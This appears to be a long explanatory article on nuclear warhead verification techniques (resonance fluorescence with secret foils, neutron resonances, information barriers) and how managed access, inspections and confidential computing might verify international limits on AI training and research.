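The Princeton protocol can miss a fake made from the wrong isotopes. Fast neutrons interact with different heavy nuclei in much the same way, so a host could replace weapons-grade plutonium (more than 90 percent plutonium-239) with reactor-grade plutonium (about 60 percent) of the same shape and get a very similar radiograph. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have therefore based their methods on nuclear resonances, which differ between isotopes. These methods are better at catching swapped isotopes, but inspectors see measurements that depend on the warhead.

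### X-rays and a secret foil

In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs an X-ray photon whose energy matches one of its energy levels, then releases the energy as new photons. The process is very selective because each resonance is only about one electronvolt wide, at photon energies of around 2 million electronvolts, and an isotope's resonances usually lie more than 10,000 electronvolts apart.

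*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed using these resonances to compare warheads. An electron beam strikes a metal target, producing X-rays with a continuous range of energies. As the X-rays pass through the warhead, each isotope removes photons at its own resonances. The remaining photons hit a foil containing the same isotopes, whose nuclei absorb and re-emit some of the photons at those resonances. Detectors beside the foil, shielded from the warhead, count the re-emitted photons. The more plutonium-239 the warhead contains, the fewer photons at that isotope's resonances reach the foil, and the weaker the foil's plutonium-239 signal.

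The host makes the foil and keeps its exact composition secret. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, give an equation for the signal. In simplified form, it is:

R = k × e^(−μD) × (1 − e^(−νX))

Here R is the count rate at one resonance, D is the amount of the isotope in the beam's path through the warhead, and X is the amount in the foil. The inspectors can work out k, μ and ν from the physics of the beam, the detectors and the isotope, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, D and X.

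Suppose 100,000 photons of the right energy enter the reference warhead and the detectors count 1,000 from the foil. The warhead may have let through 10 percent of the photons and the foil turned 10 percent of those into counts, or the percentages may have been 20 and 5. The inspectors can't tell which. But if they leave the foil in place and replace the warhead with another item, a second count of about 1,000 suggests that the item and the warhead contain the same amount of the isotope.

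A host might supply a foil without plutonium, which would make the test insensitive to plutonium. Inspectors can rule this out by checking that plutonium's characteristic peaks appear in the spectrum. The two sides can also keep the foil under joint custody between measurements.

Each detector takes one reading for the whole beam and forms no image. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) explains why this helps to hide the warhead's shape and mass. A uniform plate that lets half the photons through gives a reading of 0.5, and so does a block that covers half the beam and stops every photon that hits it, although the block could be many times heavier.

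Because of this ambiguity, the inspectors compare the two objects at several randomly chosen orientations. But many readings could reveal the object's structure. Fichtlscherer and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct a symmetrical object from repeated noisy readings. Their model left out the foil, so it does not show that inspectors could do this in a real test. Still, it suggests why a host should limit the number of orientations and, as Vavrek and colleagues recommend, use a different foil for each.

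The first results came from simulations of a Soviet warhead based on the Black Sea measurements. According to MIT News, two 21-second measurements could detect a standard set of fakes with more than 99.9 percent probability. Slides by Danagoulian show that some fakes were much easier to detect than others. Replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest signal by 107 standard deviations, while replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium, which has a more similar composition, changed it by 14.6.

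### Uranium plates and lead fakes

Vavrek and colleagues then tested the method on mock warheads at MIT. They placed plates of depleted uranium, which is mostly uranium-238, between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. In the fakes, lead with almost the same mass per unit area replaced some or all of the uranium, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the swap. The foil contained 3.2 millimetres of depleted uranium and 63.5 millimetres of aluminium. Three germanium detectors recorded the spectrum, and each object took about an hour to measure.

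The researchers added up six uranium peaks for each object and compared the total with that of the reference.

| Object | Difference from the reference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Same thin uranium plates, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| Thin plates replaced with lead (two measurements) | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thick plates replaced with lead | 10.7 |
| Half of the thick plates replaced with lead | 4.6 |

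An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have caught every fake and passed the genuine item. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of five if avoiding false accusations is the priority, but that would have missed the half-lead fake. The genuine item scored 1.7 mostly because the beam changed between the two days, so false alarms could be more common than counting statistics alone would predict.

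Real warheads would be harder to measure than the mock ones, which had 11 to 17 grams of material per square centimetre in the beam's path, compared with roughly 50 to 200 in published warhead models. The strongest resonances of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are also two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with 30 detectors and a beam 200 times as strong, could detect lead in place of the uranium core of a thick warhead in 15 to 20 minutes per orientation. Their worst case, a plutonium core inside depleted uranium, would take about five hours. The experiment did not include rotations, so it did not test the defence against fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape.

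The X-rays also irradiate the warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that their thin mock warhead received about 30 gray in an hour (one gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). Measuring the uranium warhead at their facility would take about 53 times as much beam, which by simple scaling gives a dose of about 1,600 gray per orientation. The actual dose would depend on the warhead's design and its position in the beam, but the host would need to know that the warhead's explosives and electronics could tolerate it.

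### Why a foil is weaker than zero knowledge

Inspectors can predict the flat image in the Princeton protocol but not the spectrum from a foil, because the spectrum depends on the warhead as well as the foil. Information about the warhead stays secret only if they can't separate the two effects. Kemp and colleagues had described the protection as "provably secure", but Vavrek and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge.

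The main problem is that an isotope has several resonances. Each peak gives the inspectors another equation like the one above, with different constants but the same D and X, so two peaks may be enough to solve for both. *Estimating warhead design properties from multiple resonances in physical cryptographic warhead verification* (Collins, 2018) simulated such an attack on simple warhead models. With a 2.6 MeV beam, a single measurement almost always gave the amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the beam's path with an error below 100 percent. If the true amount were 30 grams per square centimetre, the estimate would fall between 0 and 60. This is imprecise, but more than inspectors should learn under strict zero knowledge. Lowering the beam energy to 2.16 MeV made the plutonium estimates much worse, probably because the beam then excited fewer resonances.

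The MIT researchers propose putting plates of warhead material in front of the warhead and keeping their thickness secret. The X-rays pass through both, so even an inspector who solves the equations learns only the total. If the warhead has 30 grams of an isotope per square centimetre and the plates have 20, the inspector finds 50 and knows only that the warhead has no more than that. The foil then no longer needs to be secret. Some information still leaks, because the upper limit rules out heavier designs. The plates also absorb part of the beam, which makes the measurement longer, so Vavrek and colleagues left them out of their experiment.

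The plates protect the host only while the inspected items are genuine. If someone put an empty container in the beam with the same plates and foil, the count in the earlier example would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and the inspectors would know that the warhead had let through 10 percent of the photons. The foil and plates affect both measurements equally, so they cancel out of the ratio. For the same reason, using one foil with two types of warhead would reveal how much they differ. The host therefore has to control everything that enters the beam while a secret foil is in place.

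The rest of the spectrum could contain secrets too. Between 1 and 2 MeV, the total counts for the thick uranium plates and their lead replacement differed by 5 percent. Vavrek and colleagues thought this background revealed little about the materials, but called for a full analysis. They also suggested electronics that would discard everything except one peak per isotope. The electronics would solve the problem of multiple peaks, but they would be a simple information barrier that both sides would have to check.

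### Slow neutrons through a bare pit

Neutrons have resonances with nuclei too, at energies of a few electronvolts. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated an imaging system that used these resonances to compare the fissile parts of warheads (*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, 2018). The host would place a mask behind the part, with a complicated shape that complements it, much as the preloaded bubbles complement a radiograph. In the simulations, the images revealed nothing about the part's isotopes or geometry, and Hecla and Danagoulian considered the system equivalent to a physical zero-knowledge proof. However, Fichtlscherer and colleagues warn that such masks are sensitive to misalignment in a real experiment.

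In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) replaced the mask with a stack of flat metal plates and used a single detector. An accelerator produces short pulses of neutrons, and the detector times their arrival. A neutron that covers a distance d in time t has energy E = ½m(d/t)², where m is its mass, so the arrival times give the energy spectrum. The isotopes in the object and the plates produce dips in the spectrum at their resonance energies.

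The experimenters had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten to represent plutonium-240. The "genuine" object was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 millimetres of tungsten. After about five minutes per object, the test clearly rejected cylinders that were half or nine-tenths tungsten. Replacing the genuine cylinder with the half-tungsten fake was a slightly larger change than replacing weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium.

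They also made a box with the same two layers. From the front, it matched the cylinder perfectly because both were wider than the beam. Turning the objects by 45 and 90 degrees exposed the fake. Genuine copies passed at all three angles.

The host again keeps the plates' composition secret and changes the plates for each rotation. In this design, the neutrons pass straight through the object and the plates to the detector. For a uniform object, the fraction of neutrons that gets through at a resonance is e^(−σD) × e^(−σX) = e^(−σ(D+X)), where σ is the absorption strength. Extra resonances therefore give the inspectors only the sum D + X, as with the X-ray plates. A curved pit is less secure, because parts of the beam cross different thicknesses of metal, and comparing strong and weak resonances might reveal something about its shape. An empty container would also expose the pit, because the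 effect of the plates would cancel out.

The biggest practical limitation is that ordinary explosives block slow neutrons. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that the explosives in a Soviet warhead could weaken the beam about a thousandfold. The host would therefore have to remove the pit first, while inspectors made sure nobody swapped it. A beryllium shell bonded to the pit could also lengthen the measurement. Engel and Danagoulian added that someone still had to prove that no mixture of other elements could imitate plutonium or uranium.

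### Reducing the spectrum to two counts

A full spectrum contains so much data that proving it holds no secrets is hard. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a secret uranium foil with a circuit that counts neutrons only during agreed periods after each pulse. The circuit has no software and about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, of which only 15 handle the raw detector signal. Both sides could X-ray the parts or take them apart, which is impractical for a modern chip.

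The researchers compared highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium, using a portable neutron generator instead of a large accelerator. They counted neutrons in one period when uranium-235 absorbs strongly and in another when neither isotope has a resonance. Dividing the first count by the second guards against a fake that absorbs neutrons of every energy. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

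This was an easy test, because the two materials were near opposite ends of the enrichment range. It did not include plutonium or fakes with the wrong shape. The generator's output was also unstable. Count rates varied by more than 15 percent on one day, and the result comes from two days without this problem. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, and that inspectors would also have to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply. They mention related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, where researchers proposed a zero-knowledge protocol based on deep learning in 2025.

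### Which method suits which inspection?

CONFIDANTE, Sandia's detector with a rotating mask, needs no beam and so adds no radiation dose, but it is less able to identify materials. Vavrek and colleagues noted in 2017 that Sandia had not shown that CONFIDANTE could reject another neutron source with the same shape and strength. Such a source could contain much less plutonium, because most of the neutrons from plutonium come from plutonium-240. Four kilograms of plutonium with 6 percent of this isotope contain 240 grams of it, and so do 600 grams with 40 percent. If a host spread the 600 grams over the same shape, the neutron counts could be similar, apart from differences in further fissions.

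| | Preloaded bubble detectors | X-rays and foil | Slow neutrons and filter | CONFIDANTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors see | Counts that should equal a known number | A spectrum shaped by warhead and foil | A spectrum or two counts, shaped by pit and filter | An alarm if the count leaves agreed limits |
| Fakes caught in tests | Metal cubes moved, added or removed | Lead in place of uranium | Wrong mix of metals, wrong shape, wrong uranium | Different arrangements of plutonium oxide |
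| What an empty container could reveal | A radiograph of the reference | Amounts of isotopes in the beam's path | Amounts of isotopes in the beam's path | An image of the reference, if inspectors see the counts |
| Measuring time | About 40 minutes in the laboratory | About an hour in the laboratory; up to 5 hours expected for a real warhead | About 5 minutes with a laboratory accelerator | Goal of an hour for the gamma-ray version |
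| Radiation source | Neutron generator | Electron accelerator | Accelerator or portable neutron generator | The items themselves |

The times are hard to compare because the test objects differed so much. The five minutes needed for a metal cylinder is a poor guide to the time needed for a plutonium pit with a beryllium shell, and none of the beam methods has been tested on a complete warhead.

Misalignment affects the methods differently. With a single detector behind a foil, a displaced warhead may give a different reading and fail the test, but the detector can't trace the warhead's internal boundaries, as repeated tests with bubble detectors might. With CONFIDANTE, misaligned items no longer cancel each other out, so the count rises and falls as the mask turns. Krentz-Wee and Marleau studied this effect in *Sensitivity Studies for CONFIDANTE* and suggested that both sides could watch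 the data live. The later laboratory procedure, which shows inspectors only an alarm, is safer for a host whose items may be misaligned.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors might combine several techniques. For example, they could use CONFIDANTE to compare the shapes of intact warheads and slow neutrons to compare the pits after dismantlement. A fake would then have to pass both tests. But the host would have to consider the combined leaks, since an upper limit on the plutonium in a pit would reveal more to someone who also knew the pit's approximate size.

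## How does checking limits on AI differ, and would managed access help?

Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Chips then use the finished weights to answer requests, which is called inference. Most proposed limits on AI apply to training, because training the most capable systems, known as frontier models, requires huge numbers of chips working together.

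### Which limits, and which secrets?

Some proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which a developer must declare a training run or may not do it. Others would halt all large training runs. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying entirely on checks that chips run only permitted models. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but would let some training continue.

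In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose instead limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making its models more capable, which falls from 66 to 20 percent in their example. A ban could also cover the research itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that limiting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms and data would still improve the models. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt.

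| Limit | What inspectors must establish | What they could learn in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | How much calculation each training run used | The developer's schedule and methods |
| Halt to large training runs | That no large run is under way | How many chips there are and how they are connected |
| Existing models only | That the chips run only permitted models | Weights and customers' requests |
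| Cap on the share used for research | What each block of computing time was for | Research priorities |
| Ban on certain research | That nobody is developing banned methods | Algorithms and unpublished results |

The weights are especially valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithms would help a rival train a model of its own, and customers' requests may contain personal or commercial secrets. The same chips may also be used for military or intelligence work. Daley adds in War on the Rocks, a national security website, that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

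### The letter and the summits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might advance too fast for people to understand or control. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research. It did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, urged American developers to pace their work. Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

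The two governments agreed that month to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The arrangement includes no verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as confidence-building rather than arms control.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But on the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States would not allow global regulation to stifle the technology, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They had not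 announced any limit on AI development for inspectors to check.

### Countable chips, invisible work

AI hardware is easier to monitor than many weapons. A large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, and few companies can make its chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the advanced lithography machines used to make them. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the group behind the hardwired pause. Inspectors can count chips and track new ones from the factory.

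Software is much harder to control. Inspectors who watch a technician dismantle a warhead know there is one fewer, but a host that deletes a model in front of them may have a copy elsewhere. An agreement can therefore restrict the training of new models more easily than get rid of existing ones.

The same chips can do both legal and banned work. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast them with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. The contrast is weaker for chlorine, which has civilian uses, but a chemist can still confirm that a cylinder contains chlorine, while a chip looks the same whatever it is calculating.

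Plutonium emits gamma rays at energies the host cannot change, but a training run has no comparable signature. Training and inference often differ in their power use and network traffic, and inspectors could learn the typical patterns from sample jobs. However, the host writes the software and may be able to disguise these patterns. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work acknowledges that such indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate cheating. A ban on particular research would be harder still to check this way, since a banned experiment may use the chips in much the same way as a permitted one.

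Some of that research also needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had produced around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which were worth using.

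The rules would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Managed access in a data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, and six included challenge inspections. MIRI suggests that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and thinks this could begin almost immediately with current technology. The chemical weapons rules are a possible model for protecting a host's secrets during such a visit.

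Suppose two countries have banned large training runs and the chips designed for them, but still let companies serve existing models. Inspectors visit a data centre with 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. They count the racks and choose 30 at random for the host to open. If the host has put banned chips in 100 racks, the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of opening at least one. If the banned chips are all in one rack, the chance is 3 percent. Random selection is therefore likely to detect a large training run, which needs many chips, but likely to miss a small research experiment.

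A host that wants to keep inspectors out of a hall that does military work could let them check the network cables leaving it instead. Training across several halls needs fast connections between them, so finding none would suggest that the hall was not contributing to a larger run. This is similar to lifting the shroud on the missile factory's machine to look for pipes. The check would not rule out a run inside the hall, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many chips a host could shield.

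Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Chemical inspection rules let a host log off its computers, but in a data centre the computers hold much of the evidence. As a compromise, the host could cover part of a screen, so that inspectors see a list of jobs and the number of chips each one uses, but not the customer's name or request. However, the host's own software would produce that list, so inspectors would face the same problem as in Field Test 34, where the host owned the laboratory instruments.

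The host could also stop a banned run and start a legal job before the inspectors reached the hall. Under the chemical weapons rules, a host can keep inspectors waiting outside an undeclared site for several days. Nerve agent may leave traces in drains or soil for longer than that, but a host can overwrite computer files. Inspectors would therefore need evidence from before the visit, for example from network taps (which record traffic on the cables) or recomputation (rerunning some of the declared work).

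### Managed access in a laboratory

Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with a ban on AI research or making violations less likely. The list covers violations by secret government projects, established companies, and academics or small groups working on their own. Some measures resemble managed access, while others rely on intelligence agencies or on controlling the spread of models and algorithms.

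One way to check limits on AI is to review a company's code. Under managed access, an inspector might read selected files on the host's computer while an employee watched. The host could hide parts it considered unrelated, but would then have to show by other means that they contained nothing banned. This would be slow, and an inspector who understood the code well enough to judge it would also understand its secrets. Scher therefore prefers an AI reviewer that reports only possible violations. The inspectors would still have to make sure it was given all the relevant code and that nobody could trick it.

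Interviews reveal fewer secrets if inspectors ask whether a researcher has done banned research rather than how their permitted work functions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a site. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee an interview to prevent inspector misconduct, but a researcher may be afraid to report a secret government project with an official in the room.

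Whistleblowers could come forward without waiting for an interview. Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One model is an American scheme that pays people who report financial offences 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. They may become less effective if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people would know about a project.

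Companies could keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and show inspectors a selection on request when a suspicion is less urgent. Dean and Larsen would use logs of computing jobs to enforce their cap on research. They acknowledge that determined cheaters could defeat a basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

Scher also suggests challenge inspections or international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge the host country had accepted. Short notice would make it harder for officials to warn the target. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, and the same political risks would apply to AI.

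### When the leak is in the inspector's memory

The risk of admitting human inspectors depends on what they can see. An inspector without a phone or storage device could not take a frontier model's weights, because no one could memorise them. The number of racks in a hall is easy to remember, but the host may already have declared it. Human inspectors are well suited to counting equipment, checking seals and noticing an unexplained cable or a locked door.

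An algorithm may be much easier to carry away. Scher describes algorithmic secrets as often small pieces of knowledge, and an experienced researcher might learn one from a glance at the code or a chance remark. In the British and Norwegian exercises, the hosts collected the inspectors' notepads, but the inspectors could still have remembered what they had read.

Countries have accepted long-term inspectors before. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left. Scher proposes resident auditors inside AI companies and compares them to the inspectors who have worked full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who checked research plans would learn much more than the Votkinsk inspectors did at the factory gate.

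The inspectors might also go to work for a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people could advance frontier research. Inspectors who understood the work would have to come from this group, and many could easily return to the industry. Confidentiality rules and a ban on taking such jobs for a few years might reduce the risk, but would also make recruitment harder.

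When inspectors count chips and, to some extent, when they check large training runs, the host can keep its secrets separate from what inspectors need to know, as it could with the covered machine in the missile factory. Separating the two is much harder with a research ban, as it is with a warhead design, because inspectors may have to understand a new algorithm to decide whether it is legal.

### Inspections that no government has to request

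Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way around governments' reluctance to accuse each other. They based their plan on a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. A new organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and respond to requests from governments. An unexplained anomaly in the data could also trigger an inspection automatically.

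If inspections were triggered automatically, no country would have to risk retaliation by making an accusation, and a powerful ally could not so easily discourage one. Inspections would probably become more common, as participants in the 2002 Washington workshop wanted for chemical weapons. The host might find a visit less insulting if everyone knew that a computer had flagged its power use.

Ordinary events would also set off the alarm. Suppose the organisation checks 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. It would have to make 120 unnecessary inspections a year, compared with the 200 industry inspections the OPCW planned for 2025. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Governments would have to agree on the threshold, and a country that feared inspection could press for one that was almost impossible to reach. The organisation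 would also depend on countries to supply honest data.

### Undeclared sites

Managed access applies only once inspectors know which site to visit. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a research ban, because a country could use them to run both experiments and AI systems that do the research. A challenge inspection can cover an undeclared building, but only if someone suspects it.

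Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the compute threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment and power use, but small ones look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk. Better algorithms could make the search even harder by reducing the number of chips needed to break the rules.

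The hardwired pause proposal accepts that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer. But it argues that training a model well beyond today's frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the host would have to deceive the world about them throughout. This is a good answer for a halt to large training runs, at least until algorithms become much more efficient, but it helps less with a research ban.

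Scher suggests that inspectors could review the training code at large, monitored data centres for methods that had no legal origin, because a secret group that discovered a better algorithm might want to use it there. This would not stop the secret research, but it could prevent the group from running the algorithm on most of the world's chips.

### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a threshold. It is meant to give each country warning of what the other is doing while letting both keep developing AI. To check that a run stayed within its declared limits, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the job. Each additional piece of information would make cheating harder but also reveal more about the run.

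Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find banned runs, but also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of short compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, much as repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal the mass of plutonium in a warhead. Inspectors could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. If the host limited the data to prevent this, politicians in the inspecting country could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

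Daley proposes a design rule called filterability, under which the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks no one has yet shown that this could work against a determined government.

Inspection methods can differ greatly in how many secrets they expose, however. In Field Test 34, Geiger counter readings and a look through an open door helped inspectors much more than X-rays did and exposed far fewer secrets. An AI agreement could likewise start with chip counts and cable checks, which reveal fairly little, and leave code review for serious suspicions. This would ease Daley's problem, but only for limits that inspectors can check without reading the code.

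### Is politics the main obstacle?

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles have been political. It also says that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control inspections check that rivals are keeping an agreement with each other, so the rivals must first want one.

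Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

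In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I scored about 59 and the INF Treaty 54, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. The researchers thought political conditions explained the exceptions better than danger did. The scores depend on weights they chose themselves, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

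The politics of limiting AI are not promising. Daley notes that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead has little reason to warn its rival. In China, the Global Times opinion article *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* warned that Washington could use the language of arms control to make its technological advantage permanent.

But better technology for protecting secrets might make some governments more willing to accept inspectors. Fear of exposing commercial and defence secrets was one reason the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect countries to allow more transparency if they think the risks from AI are greater.

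A serious accident could change governments' minds quickly. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, AI security advisers Jeremie and Edouard Harris doubt that the US Senate would ratify a treaty but think a deadly incident could push Trump and Xi into a direct deal. Jeremie Harris says the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist. Panda and McKeon also recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

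If a deal came before verification tools were ready, countries might have to switch data centres off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that a pause today would probably mean shutdowns checked by inspectors and satellites. Managed access would suit this well, because inspectors could confirm that the power was off and seal the racks without seeing any code, weights or customer data. But companies would have to stop serving their existing models, even though most of the proposed limits would let them continue.

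## Could an information barrier work for an AI data centre?

An information barrier for a data centre would take in private computing records, such as customers' requests and the model's answers, instead of radiation measurements. It would release an agreed finding, for example that every job in a sample used a permitted model. This could show inspectors what the chips were doing before the inspection, which they can't learn by walking around the building.

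An information barrier for an AI data centre would have to be far more complicated than its nuclear counterpart. A person could check the Apple IIe barrier's whole program line by line. A data centre's barrier may have to run a model again to confirm that it produced a particular answer, which takes chips about as advanced as the ones under inspection.

### Confidential computing

Cloud companies already sell something similar, called confidential computing. A processor sets aside a protected area, or secure enclave, and encrypts the data there so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the software inside the enclave, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer can check this signature before sending any data.

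OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot of this approach with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. It aimed to let an outside evaluator test a model inside an enclave. The evaluator would not see the model's weights, the company would not see the test questions, and both would get the results. Both sides had secrets to protect, unlike in a warhead inspection. But the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, so it is weak evidence about how the approach would work if the host were a government trying to cheat.

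In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya doubts that rival states would rely on commercial enclaves. They would have to believe that the manufacturer could keep out foreign governments and would also resist its own. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that an American chip company had not given its signing keys to the US government. The host can also try to tamper with the chips, because they are in its own building. Inspectors have the same worries about rigged instruments in nuclear inspections.

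### One request, from cable to verdict

Cankaya's paper sets out a design for 2026 that needs no chip trusted by both sides. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels along a cable into a group of chips, and the summary comes back the same way. A network tap on the cable hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which commit the host to the traffic as the cryptographic escrow would commit North Korea to its list of warheads. The host keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job.

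Weeks later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, including those for the contract. The host must then bring the original data to a guarded audit room inside the data centre, where computers carry out the check:

1. They hash the data again and compare the result with the hashes the inspectors already hold.
2. They rerun the job on the model the host says it used, and check that it produces the same summary.
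3. They check the job against the treaty, for example by confirming that the model is on the permitted list.
4. They release a result in a format agreed beforehand. If nothing is wrong, this could simply be the list of hashes they checked.

If the host can't produce data that match the hashes, it fails the inspection outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate.

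The inspectors never see the contract or the weights, and they don't have to decide in advance everything they might want to check. As long as the host keeps the data, the inspectors can propose a better test later and apply it to old records, so a cheating host would have to guess what future software might detect. This partly answers Daley's concern that inspectors could store data and analyse them years later, because the data stay with the host. But each new test could reveal more of the host's secrets, so the design allows for a simple device that runs a program only if both sides have signed it.

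The audit room could instead be outside the data centre. Harack and colleagues, in a 2025 Oxford study of AI verification, proposed a neutral data centre for such checks. A single shared site would be easier to guard than an audit room in every data centre, but the host would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya prefers to keep even encrypted secrets in the host's data centre.

### Getting by without a trusted chip

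Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build a general-purpose processor that two rival states could both trust, partly because nuclear researchers spent three decades on a similar problem. In the proposed design, each side trusts only its own computers and uses them to check the other's. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts, such as optical splitters, which copy the light in one glass fibre into two. Some splitters are two fibres fused together, so an inspector can check them for tampering under a microscope.

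The tap, for example, belongs to the inspectors, so the host will worry that it might send out more than hashes. A splitter therefore gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, which the host compares with hashes it calculates from its own records. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in some property of the light, so the host also passes the signals through a relay. The relay converts them to electricity and back to light, and sends them at times the tap can't control. The inspectors will then worry that the relay might alter the hashes, so a second splitter gives them a copy of the relay's output.

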